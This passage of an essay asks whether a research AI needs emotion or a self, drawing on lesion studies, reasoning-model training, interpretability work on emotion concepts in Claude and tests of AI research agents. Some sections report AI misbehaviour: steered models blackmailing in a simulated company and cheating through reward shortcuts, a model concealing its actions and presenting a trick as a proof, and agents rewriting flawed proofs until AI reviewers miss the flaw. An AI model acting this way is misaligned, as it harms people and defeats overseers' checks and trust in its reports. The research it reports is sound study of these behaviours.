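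Losing the advantage is a much smaller loss than losing a sense of self. *Preserved self-awareness following extensive bilateral brain damage*, by Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, reports that most aspects of self-awareness survived damage to the medial prefrontal cortex and two other regions that many researchers had thought essential to it. *Causal Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Neural Systems* divides the bias towards oneself into an automatic part and a deliberate part. Ventromedial damage was associated with a weaker automatic bias, while the deliberate part depended on other areas, so a patient may think about himself less readily but still be able to do it on purpose.

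Mind-wandering is another sign of how much people think about their own lives, because wandering thoughts are often about a person's past or plans. For *Ventromedial prefrontal damage reduces mind-wandering and biases its temporal focus*, Bertossi and Ciaramelli (2016) gave people computer tasks, such as judging whether digits were odd or even, and interrupted them from time to time to ask what they were thinking. Patients with ventromedial damage reported wandering thoughts less often than healthy people or patients with other injuries. When their minds did wander, it was mostly to the present and never to the future. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes one such patient, whose wife said that he sometimes remarked on things around him but never mentioned a thought that had simply occurred to him.

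In a later experiment, reported in *vmPFC damage reduces mind-wandering, but not other classes of off-task thought* (2026), Ciaramelli, Pollarini and colleagues had people watch for patterns of vertical lines for half an hour. In one session, words such as "seaside" occasionally appeared on the screen to provoke wandering thoughts. A healthy person might see the word and start thinking about last summer's holiday. The nine patients with ventromedial damage were less likely to drift off in this way. The experiment suggested that the ventromedial area generates wandering thoughts.

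These patients had a median score of 32.5 on a test of reasoning with visual patterns, compared with 30.25 for the healthy group. This is fairly direct evidence that people can solve unfamiliar puzzles while thinking much less about their own past and future, although a study of nine patients could have missed a small or moderate difference.

Evidence from healthy people supports the link between the medial prefrontal cortex and mind-wandering. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex dampens mind-wandering*, Bertossi, Peccenini and colleagues (2017) passed a weak current over the area. This reduced mind-wandering in men but not in women, and people's stray thoughts became more about others and less about themselves.

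### What each loss costs

Losing accurate confidence or self-related thought does little harm to people's ability to solve problems set by an examiner. Fleming's patients answered as many questions correctly as other people did, and Ciaramelli's patients were good at the visual puzzles. Both losses might matter more in research. A scientist who can't tell which of her measurements are doubtful will waste time repeating good ones. A scientist whose mind never wanders to next year's work may have fewer questions to investigate, though nobody has tested this.

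Weaker doubt and a lack of regret seem more harmful because they affect how people correct mistakes. The patients who believed advertisements could presumably have reasoned well from true premises, but a researcher also has to reject false ones. Those who felt no regret could use the odds on the wheels, but they didn't benefit from seeing what they had missed. In both cases, the damage was in or near an area that also affects emotion and valuation, so it is hard to say which loss caused these problems.

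### Adding a habit to a machine

Neurologists have to study whatever injuries they find, but researchers who work on language models can add or remove a single habit and compare the result with an otherwise identical copy. Reasoning models are useful for this because developers train them to write out long working before they answer, and the working often includes remarks such as "wait" or "let's verify this" that look like self-doubt.

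*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines why some models improve much more than others from the same training. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% correct and Llama at about 30%.

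Gandhi's team looked for four habits in the models' working:

| Habit | What it looks like in the game |
|---|---|
| Verification | Comparing a result with the target |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that has failed |
| Setting subgoals | Aiming for an 8 first, in order to multiply it by 4 |
| Working backwards | Starting from 32 and asking what divides it |

Before the training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples that contained the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

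The researchers tested whether the examples had helped just by teaching Llama to write more or by showing it correct answers. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at about 30–35%. Examples that used the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama was learning the habits themselves.

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. If Llama almost never drops a failing approach, training has little chance to reinforce that habit. In the version of Llama trained on all four habits, checking and backtracking became more common as training went on, while the other two declined, which suggests that checking and backtracking were the most useful for this game.

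The result is good evidence that self-checking can make a machine learn better, but it comes from two small models and one game. In that game, as in matchstick problems, a player can also see immediately whether an answer is right, whereas researchers often can't tell whether theirs are.

The checks were also very modest. One of Qwen's comments, "8*35 is 280 which is too high", is about a number, not Qwen's own ability or character. Gandhi and colleagues report that later in training, Qwen often stopped making such comments and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. It still rejected wrong answers, but it no longer wrote anything that resembled doubt.

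### Several voices in one model

A model's written reasoning can also read like a discussion, with a proposed method, an objection that the method ignores a condition in the question, and a suggested compromise. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) argues that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ reason well partly because they imitate a conversation between people with different points of view.

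The paper supports this with training experiments. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to use more conversational behaviour. Models first trained on examples written as conversations then improved substantially faster than those first trained on monologues.

Faster improvement doesn't necessarily lead to a higher final score. A conversation also differs from a monologue in several ways. It probably contains more objections, and if the objections are what helps, a monologue with just as many might work equally well. Gandhi's results make this plausible, because Llama improved after learning to check and backtrack.

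A debate also doesn't require several selves, or even one that cares about winning. A student preparing for a debate can write out both sides without believing either.

### Changes of approach that rarely help

A model's working looks most human when it suddenly changes approach. Earlier research reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had "aha" moments in which it identified a mistake and found the right answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such changes in more than a million reasoning traces, from hundreds of stages of training and three kinds of problem.

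Changes of approach were rare, didn't become more common during training, and seldom made the answer more accurate. The paper concludes that they are signs of an unstable process rather than a built-in ability to correct mistakes.

This need not contradict Gandhi's finding that backtracking helps, because the two studies measured different things. Gandhi's team measured how much a model improved over a course of training after it had learned certain habits. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured whether changing approach partway through an answer improved that answer. Backtracking can also be a response to an obvious error, such as a sum that comes to 280 when the target is 75, whereas a model can change its approach when nothing has gone wrong.

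Another reason to be careful about changes that a model makes unprompted is that they may happen mostly on hard problems, which the model was likely to get wrong anyway. An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding when the change happens.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this by triggering changes when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. If it gives one word a probability of 97%, the entropy is low. If it gives four words 25% each, the entropy is two bits. Changes triggered at moments of high entropy reliably improved accuracy.

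A second look can therefore help a model if it comes at the right time, and the model doesn't have to decide when. A few lines of code can monitor the entropy and insert the prompt. This is a little like the help that athymhormic patients get from a carer, except that the code responds to a measurement of the model's own uncertainty.

### Taking away the word "wait"

If remarks like "wait" are useful, models should do worse without them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) tests this with a method called NoWait. The researchers ran QwQ-32B on a set of competition mathematics problems 32 times and listed 15 common words associated with second thoughts, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". They then stopped models from producing those words. The paper reports that this made reasoning more efficient and kept performance acceptable.

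*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more selective method, aimed at passages where a model rechecks its work only to confirm it. A model tends to give the first word of such a passage a lower probability than the first word of other kinds of reflection. The researchers therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability fell below a threshold. Thresholds up to 30% shortened the reasoning without harming performance and had little effect on other kinds of reflection.

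These experiments show that much of the apparent self-doubt in a model's working is unnecessary, but not that checking is. Blocking "wait" removes one common way to begin a check, but the model can still write "8 × 35 is too high" or just try another number, as Qwen did. To remove checking, researchers would have to stop the model from comparing its results with the question, which would probably do much more harm.

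### Checking without concern for oneself

A machine can check its work without any concern for itself, at least when the problem has a clear answer. In Countdown, the model only needs to compare its result with the target and have something to do if they differ. The game gives it no reason to consider what kind of system it is or what will happen to it if it fails.

To decide when to check its work, the machine needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which is a small piece of knowledge about itself. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds any error, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is more than 1 in 60. The machine also needs a measure of how bad an error would be, but the laboratory can supply that, just as it can supply the value of a coating that works. The machine has to treat an error as bad for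 the project, but it doesn't have to treat it as bad for itself.

The evidence from patients supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Medial prefrontal damage can reduce self-related thought, and people with ventromedial damage can still solve puzzles and judge their confidence in their answers. But these results come from different groups of patients. The best evidence would be a single patient who had largely stopped thinking about himself but could still tell, over a long piece of work, which of his conclusions to distrust.

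Doubting what other people claim may be harder to separate from emotion. The patients who believed advertisements too readily had damage in an area where injury often dulls emotion, and Asp's theory is that doubt is partly a feeling. A research AI would also need to doubt other people's claims whenever it read a paper with a mistake in it. Playing Countdown gives no practice at this, because every number a player receives is correct.

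## Whether findings about brains apply to machines

People who cite Damasio's patients in arguments about AI usually reason in four steps:

1. Brain damage took away the patients' emotions.
2. The patients then made bad choices.
3. So people need emotion to choose well.
4. So an AI needs emotion to choose well.

The first two steps overstate what happened to the patients. Elliot kept some of his emotions, and patients with similar damage chose well in the reordered card game. A safer claim is that the damage dulled the patients' emotions and made some of their choices worse.

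The other two steps are inferences. The third assumes that the loss of emotion caused the bad choices, and the fourth assumes that machines need whatever people need.

### The horn and the battery

In *Damasio's Error*, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2009) attacks the third step by comparing it to an argument about cars. Damage to a car's battery can stop both the horn from working and the car from starting, because the horn and the starter motor both depend on the battery. This doesn't show that the car needs a working horn to start, since it would still start if a mechanic disconnected the horn.

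Emotion and good judgement could likewise depend on a common mechanism in the frontal lobes. Sloman first published this objection in the late 1990s, and he complains that even people who had read it kept citing Damasio's argument approvingly. He suspects that they wanted the conclusion to be true because they think people overrate logic and problem-solving. That might explain why the argument is popular, but it isn't evidence for or against emotion being necessary, and Sloman accepts that the conclusion could still be true.

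Damasio's argument rests on more than two losses that happened together. He also proposed a mechanism, the somatic marker, by which emotion guides choice. Good evidence for this mechanism would strengthen the claim that one loss caused the other, but the evidence is mixed. People with pure autonomic failure, whose bodies react weakly to alarming events, were not impaired at the gambling game.

Sloman also thinks it is obvious from experience that people can calmly settle a conflict between two motives by using learned preferences or principles. For example, a woman who has promised to help a friend move house may turn down a concert ticket without any struggle, because she keeps her promises. This is weak evidence against Damasio, who allows that markers can work without the person noticing them. Sloman replies that calling every preference and principle an emotion would make Damasio's conclusion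 trivial. He is right, since by that definition even a chess program would have emotions.

### A sample of one

Even if people need emotion, the fourth step doesn't follow. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study, as Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires*, so researchers have to separate what any intelligence would need from what people happen to have.

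There are three reasons not to treat an injured brain as a guide to every possible mind. First, evolution often joins functions that a designer would keep apart. Food and air share part of the human throat, which is why people choke, whereas an engineer would give a machine separate pipes for fuel and air. Fear may be a similar case, since it alerts a person to danger and also speeds up her heart so that she can run. A machine that studies alloys needs some way to recognise danger, but it doesn't need to run. Second, Yudkowsky describes the brain as a grab-bag of ad hoc mechanisms. Third, Drexler points out that developers don't select machines for survival.

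Bakshi's remedy is to keep a requirement only if it seems necessary for any general intelligence and is supported by at least two independent fields from among AI research, anthropology, law and economics. But the last three mostly study people, so their agreement could reflect a peculiarity of humans.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) replies to Damasio more directly. Damasio traces reasoning back to the body's need to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing world, and that another goal of similar difficulty could give a machine the same need for intelligence. They count affect as a human property and think an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent. But they still require motivation for intelligence, because a system that only predicts symbols cannot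 treat one outcome as better than another.

Their position is therefore close to the view that thinking needs valuation but not feeling. It depends partly on their definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

The case for the fourth step is stronger if it rests on what emotions do. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe emotions as signals that summarise a situation and change an animal's behaviour all at once. Frustration, for instance, signals that the current approach is failing. Any system that has to cope with new situations would benefit from such a signal, whatever the system is made of. Suppose a research machine has tried six treatments for its alloy without success and has used most of its budget.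 It could reconsider every part of its plan separately, or a single measure of how badly the work is going could lead it to stop making small adjustments and look for a different approach.

A designer might still prefer separate parts, such as a budget counter, a clock and an estimate of the chance of success, because people could inspect each one. But the parts may favor different actions, and the system would then need to resolve the conflict quickly, which a common signal would let it do. So the argument from limited resources, which Gros also made, is fairly convincing about the need for this function. Different mechanisms could perform it, though, and nothing in the argument requires the signal to involve a body or a feeling.

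### Training a reasoning model without a value function

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows how far a machine can get without a value function, a supposedly essential part that estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. Its developers trained it to reason by reinforcement learning without one.

They used a simpler method. The model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics problem. A program compares each final result with the known solution and gives a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a further reward for setting out the working in the required format. The training procedure then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

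A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for one answer, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. A is called the advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

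The group average partly replaces a value function, because it shows how well the model usually does on that problem. But if a right answer contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the rest of the answer. If all eight answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which was closest.

DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that a machine can learn to reason well without a separately trained value function. This agrees with Sutskever's concession that such a function mainly saves time. The reward used in training is still a form of valuation, but it came from the people who chose the problems and decided what counted as success. For requests with no single correct answer, DeepSeek also used models trained to score answers by human preferences.

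The finished model may also have learned to judge its own progress. Training it to reach right answers could reinforce an internal signal of which steps are promising, even though nobody built a component for that purpose.

### Could the training signal itself be a feeling?

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that this arithmetic involves feeling, although it doesn't seem to. Berg claims that the good or bad quality of an experience is simply the difference between the outcome and the system's goal. If so, nothing could learn by evaluating its results without having at least a minimal experience. A thermostat would feel nothing because it never learns, but training a language model would already produce feelings.

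Berg argues that a learning system needs the direction of its error as well as the size. Berg thinks that if a system registers an outcome as bad and uses this to avoid similar outcomes, there is nothing left for a feeling to add. Berg compares feeling to heat, which physicists stopped treating as separate from the motion of molecules.

But physicists could measure heat and motion independently and check that they changed together. Nobody has an independent way to measure feeling in a training program, so the corresponding identity is an assumption. Berg's evidence comes from brains. Damage to the insula, a region that processes signals from the body, impairs people's feelings as well as their sense of their bodily state. As in Sloman's battery example, one fault affected two things. Berg also cites an experiment in which people received a fixed dose of an opioid painkiller. Positive expectations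 doubled the pain relief, and negative expectations eliminated it. This is striking evidence that evaluation affects feeling in people, but it doesn't show that every evaluation is felt.

Some evidence also counts against a single link between valuation and feeling. Depleting an animal's dopamine stops it from seeking rewards but leaves its signs of enjoyment largely intact. Berg replies that wanting and liking are two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of experience. That may be true, but if Berg can explain every dissociation by adding another kind of evaluation, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

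### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers can now look for something like emotion inside a machine. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, studied the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then used the stories to find a pattern of internal activity for each one.

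A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a direction associated with desperation by subtracting the average list for stories of all kinds from the average list for stories about desperate people. In a simplified example with three numbers, if the average is (5, 2, 1) for stories about desperate people and (3, 2, 2) for stories of all kinds, the direction is (2, 0, −1). Researchers can then check how strongly the numbers point in that direction while the model reads something new. They can also add the difference to the numbers as the model works, which is called steering.

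Similar emotions have similar directions, and the main differences between directions correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

Steering changed what the model did. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, summarise a test set in a simulated company, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone:

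| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" and away from "calm" | 72% |
| In the opposite direction | 0% |

According to Chandaria and colleagues, the blackmail results came from an early version of the model that Anthropic never released. Steering the model towards desperation also made it more likely to cheat on tasks, for example by finding a shortcut that earned the reward without doing the work.

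These large effects show that the model uses the representations, but not that it feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. If researchers found a direction for rain and steered the model towards it, the model might start recommending umbrellas, which would show only that the representation affects its output. The same pattern for desperation also appears whether the desperate person is a character in a story, the user or the model itself. A novelist needs to understand a character's despair to write about it, but she doesn't have to feel despair while writing.

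The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think the findings show emotion, even setting aside whether Claude feels anything. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a creature responds. When someone is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster, and her body prepares to act, and these changes last as long as the danger does. They think Claude does something like the interpreting but not the reorganising. They add that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a stable pattern for fear in Claude looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means.

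Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model had emotions, with or without a body or conscious feelings, if researchers found sustained changes in its processing, such as narrowed attention. This standard is reasonable, but they are too confident that the model fails it. They point out that the network performs the same sequence of operations for every word. However, a fixed sequence can still give more weight to some parts of a text than to others, and the words a model has already written influence those that follow, so a change could last for a whole answer. Steering experiments that record only whether the model blackmails someone can't show whether its attention narrowed.

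### Useful machinery or imitation?

Chandaria and colleagues suggest that these patterns might be an example of convergence. Animals and language models both face many unfamiliar situations, so both may have developed internal signals that summarise how things are going and adjust behaviour to match. If so, a capable machine would tend to develop something like emotion even if nobody wanted it to. The machine would not have to be conscious, and some of the team think current models very likely feel nothing.

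The rival explanation is that the model learned these patterns from human writing. People write a great deal about desperate characters, and a model that predicts text well has to represent how such characters behave. Chandaria and colleagues take this explanation seriously, but argue that imitation would explain only why the patterns exist, not why they would reorganise the way the model works on a problem.

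The blackmail results fit imitation as well as convergence. Desperate people in stories and news reports lie, cheat and take risks, so a model that had only learned from those accounts might well do the same when researchers turned up its desperation. Convergence also requires the signals to be useful, and a higher rate of blackmail doesn't show that the model became better at solving problems.

The patterns might not represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a search for emotions would pick up part of this information and miss the rest.

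Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model tried to prove something that could not be proved. The desperation pattern grew stronger during its honest attempts and weakened when it settled on a trivial trick. The pattern rose briefly when the model doubted the trick, then patterns for hope and satisfaction replaced it as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction makes little sense here because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with a wrong proof until someone finds the mistake, so this case doesn't rule out something that works like an emotion.

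The steering results are harder to explain by emotion alone. In Mythos Preview, steering towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards unpleasant ones made the model deliberate more. Steering towards "perfectionist", a character trait, had the same cautious effect as steering towards "paranoid". This makes sense if both put the model into a situation that calls for care. In the earlier model, steering towards desperation produced more cheating with no visible distress in the text, whereas steering away from calm produced cheating along with capital letters and interrupted sentences.

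Peiris suggests measuring the same events in two ways and comparing the results. Anthropic had used a method that finds patterns in the model's activity without starting from a list of emotions to examine cases where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic found patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but didn't report what the emotion patterns did in those cases. If the emotion patterns stayed flat while the concealment patterns were strong, something other than the 171 emotions would be causing the behaviour. Researchers could also check whether patterns associated with cheating appear before desperation rises. If they do, desperation probably isn't the cause.

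Those tests could separate emotions from situations, but they wouldn't tell convergence from imitation, because a model could have learned either kind of pattern from text or developed it because it was useful. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change what the model learns from. Two experiments could do this:

| Experiment | Prediction if the patterns are imitation | Prediction if they are useful machinery |
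|---|---|---|
| Train a system on hard problems with limited time, using no human writing about emotion | No broad signal of how things are going appears | Such a signal appears, and blocking it makes the system worse at unfamiliar problems |
| Train a model on text in which desperate people slow down and check their work, then train it on hard problems | Steering towards desperation makes the model careful, and continues to do so | The effect shifts towards whatever helps the model solve the problems |

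In the first experiment, researchers would also need to block other signals of similar size for comparison, since damaging any part of a network may worsen its performance. Chandaria and colleagues describe such a comparison for a different structure, a group of components in the middle layers of language models that carry information jointly. Disabling that group harmed performance much more than disabling other components of comparable size.

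A useful signal in the first experiment would support the convergence claim, but the signal might be an ordinary value function. To count as emotion-like by Goldenberg and Gross's standard, it would also have to change what the system attended to and how it searched, and keep doing so as long as the difficulty lasted. The second experiment would be harder to set up, because desperate people behave recklessly in so much human writing that researchers would have to rewrite an enormous amount of it.

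## Research systems without a full agent personality

Developers can build a research system without first settling whether language models have emotions. Research consists of several jobs, and a single system doesn't have to do all of them.

To find out why the alloy cracks in the cold, somebody has to choose that question over others, think of possible causes, judge which are worth testing, and decide how much time and money each test should get. Somebody also has to check the results and keep the work going for weeks. One metallurgist might do all this, and she also has a self and a character.

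A laboratory could instead give each job to a person, a language model or an ordinary program. The table compares three designs: a person questioning a non-agentic predictor, a model that generates ideas for a proof checker to accept or reject, and an autonomous agent that works on a research question for days.

| Job | Predictor with a person asking | Idea generator with a proof checker | Autonomous research agent |
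|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Person | Person, usually from known open problems | Person for the main question, agent for the smaller ones |
| Producing ideas | Person, with suggestions from the machine | Model | Agent |
| Judging ideas | Person, using the machine's probabilities | Model while it works, people afterwards | Agent, with AI reviewers |
| Allocating effort | Person | People, who limit the computing time | Agent, within a budget |
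| Checking results | Person, by experiment | Proof checker for validity, people for meaning | Agent's own tests, then human experts |
| Persisting over days | Person | Program that keeps the model running | Program that keeps the model running, plus the agent's notes |
| Having a self and a character | Only the person | Nobody has to supply one | Often left over from training, with no assigned job |

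Even an autonomous agent's persistence may come from a simple loop. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that sends the model a request, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met.

The predictor is the least tested design, because Bengio's Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. People who put questions to an AI today usually use a language model trained to behave like an assistant. This can work well. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model, in an ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems.

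### Hundreds of proofs, mostly from one prompt each

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

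Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, but *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the usual procedure. One was a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, and people also edited that paper for readability.

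If OpenAI's account is right, this is the best evidence so far for Smigrodzki's view that a machine can invent things without drives of its own. Someone gave the model a question and one push, and it did hours of original work. None of the reports on athymhormic patients describes anything similar.

The account may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He also wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, thousands by its own count. If each of the 372 groups came from one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried, though this excludes results OpenAI thought too minor.

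It is also unclear who chose the questions. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

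The ideas may be less original than one would expect from the number of theorems. Scientific American describes an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model whose key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credits such results to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap, but Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Combining old ideas in a new and useful way counts as creativity, and patients with damage near the front of the left lateral cortex found this hard.

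### What a proof checker can confirm

Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have such a version. The rest depend on human readers or OpenAI's own checks.

Within a day or so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's later article says outside experts did. Zvi notes that the error occurred in papers without Lean proofs, where one would expect it.

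Experts had already caught a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians had set for AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company later said that at least five of its attempts were probably right, but experts had rejected one it had been confident about.

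Formal checking avoids much of this uncertainty, but it can be laborious. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, describes a proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was longer because it had to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the ordinary version could cite. Machines can now do much of this work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

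Lean checks only the code it receives. Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes code doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but it shows that someone still has to compare the code with the claim.

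A valid proof can also be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said that companies see combining machine-learned insight with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. OpenAI's manuscripts are good evidence that the combination works in mathematics. But most sciences have nothing like the proof checker Lean, and a metallurgist's explanation of a crack can be free of logical errors and still be false.

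### A mathematician and a team of agents

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that leaves more of the judging to a person. The user discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves the research question and goals. The coordinator divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. AI reviewers must approve each report before the system marks the work as complete. If they keep rejecting a report, the coordinator asks the user for help.

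The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about groups, a kind of algebraic structure. A finite list of rules can define a group. The question was whether every finite group has such a list in which dropping any one rule would make the group infinite.

Some of the agents looked for lists without this property and found two. They recognised that this didn't settle the question, since the same groups might have other lists. Then an AI reviewer found a way to prove that the answer was yes, and the agents switched to writing up that proof. Another review found a gap, so the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read the failed proof anyway, thought its strategy "really, really clever", and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof.

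The system produced most of the ideas and found the flaw, but a person had to recognize that the flawed proof was worth saving. Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the area. Other users had mixed experiences, and some found it less useful for their work.

The system can also work without a person. It solved 23 of the 48 research-level problems (48%) that Epoch AI gave it from the hardest part of the FrontierMath test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the language model inside it, had solved 19% on its own. The comparison favours the larger system because it had its own tools and no limit on how much it could write. The score was a record in May 2026, but progress has been fast. By October, OpenAI said its model had saturated the company's existing mathematics benchmarks.

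Zheng and colleagues also report that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, it may keep rewriting it until the AI reviewer no longer detects the flaw. The error remains, and people may also find it harder to spot. They say this is relatively rare, but it makes AI reviewers a poor substitute for a formal checker or an expert.

Anthropic (2026) discusses another example of shared work, a physics paper in which people identified the problem and a model found a simpler formula for the answer. Researchers have already used the same approach on a related problem about gravity. Anthropic leaves open how far this pattern extends to problems with less algebraic structure.

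### Six days alone with a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have to make more of the decisions themselves. They took the central questions of two AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model, additional money for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

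One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data it can't handle.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors were impressed by the literature review and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

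Both papers were poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona agent's paper got 2 and the other agent's got 1. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budget for the language model.

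Each agent could send its draft to another copy of the model for review. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

These results may not generalise far. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The test covered only two questions, although a further run on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The AI reviewers may also be less perceptive than they seem, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

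### Is judgement the weak point?

The contrast with mathematics suggests that judgement is a weak point. Judgement in research includes choosing a worthwhile question, deciding when to abandon an approach, and recognising when the result is good enough. Kirgis's agents failed at the last two. The experiment doesn't show whether they could have chosen a good question, because people chose it for them.

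The mathematical model needed less of this judgement because its problems came with clear criteria for a solution, while the persona agent had to decide what evidence would answer its question. A mathematical model may still abandon good approaches too soon, but OpenAI can leave its failures unreported, and one success is enough to solve a problem.

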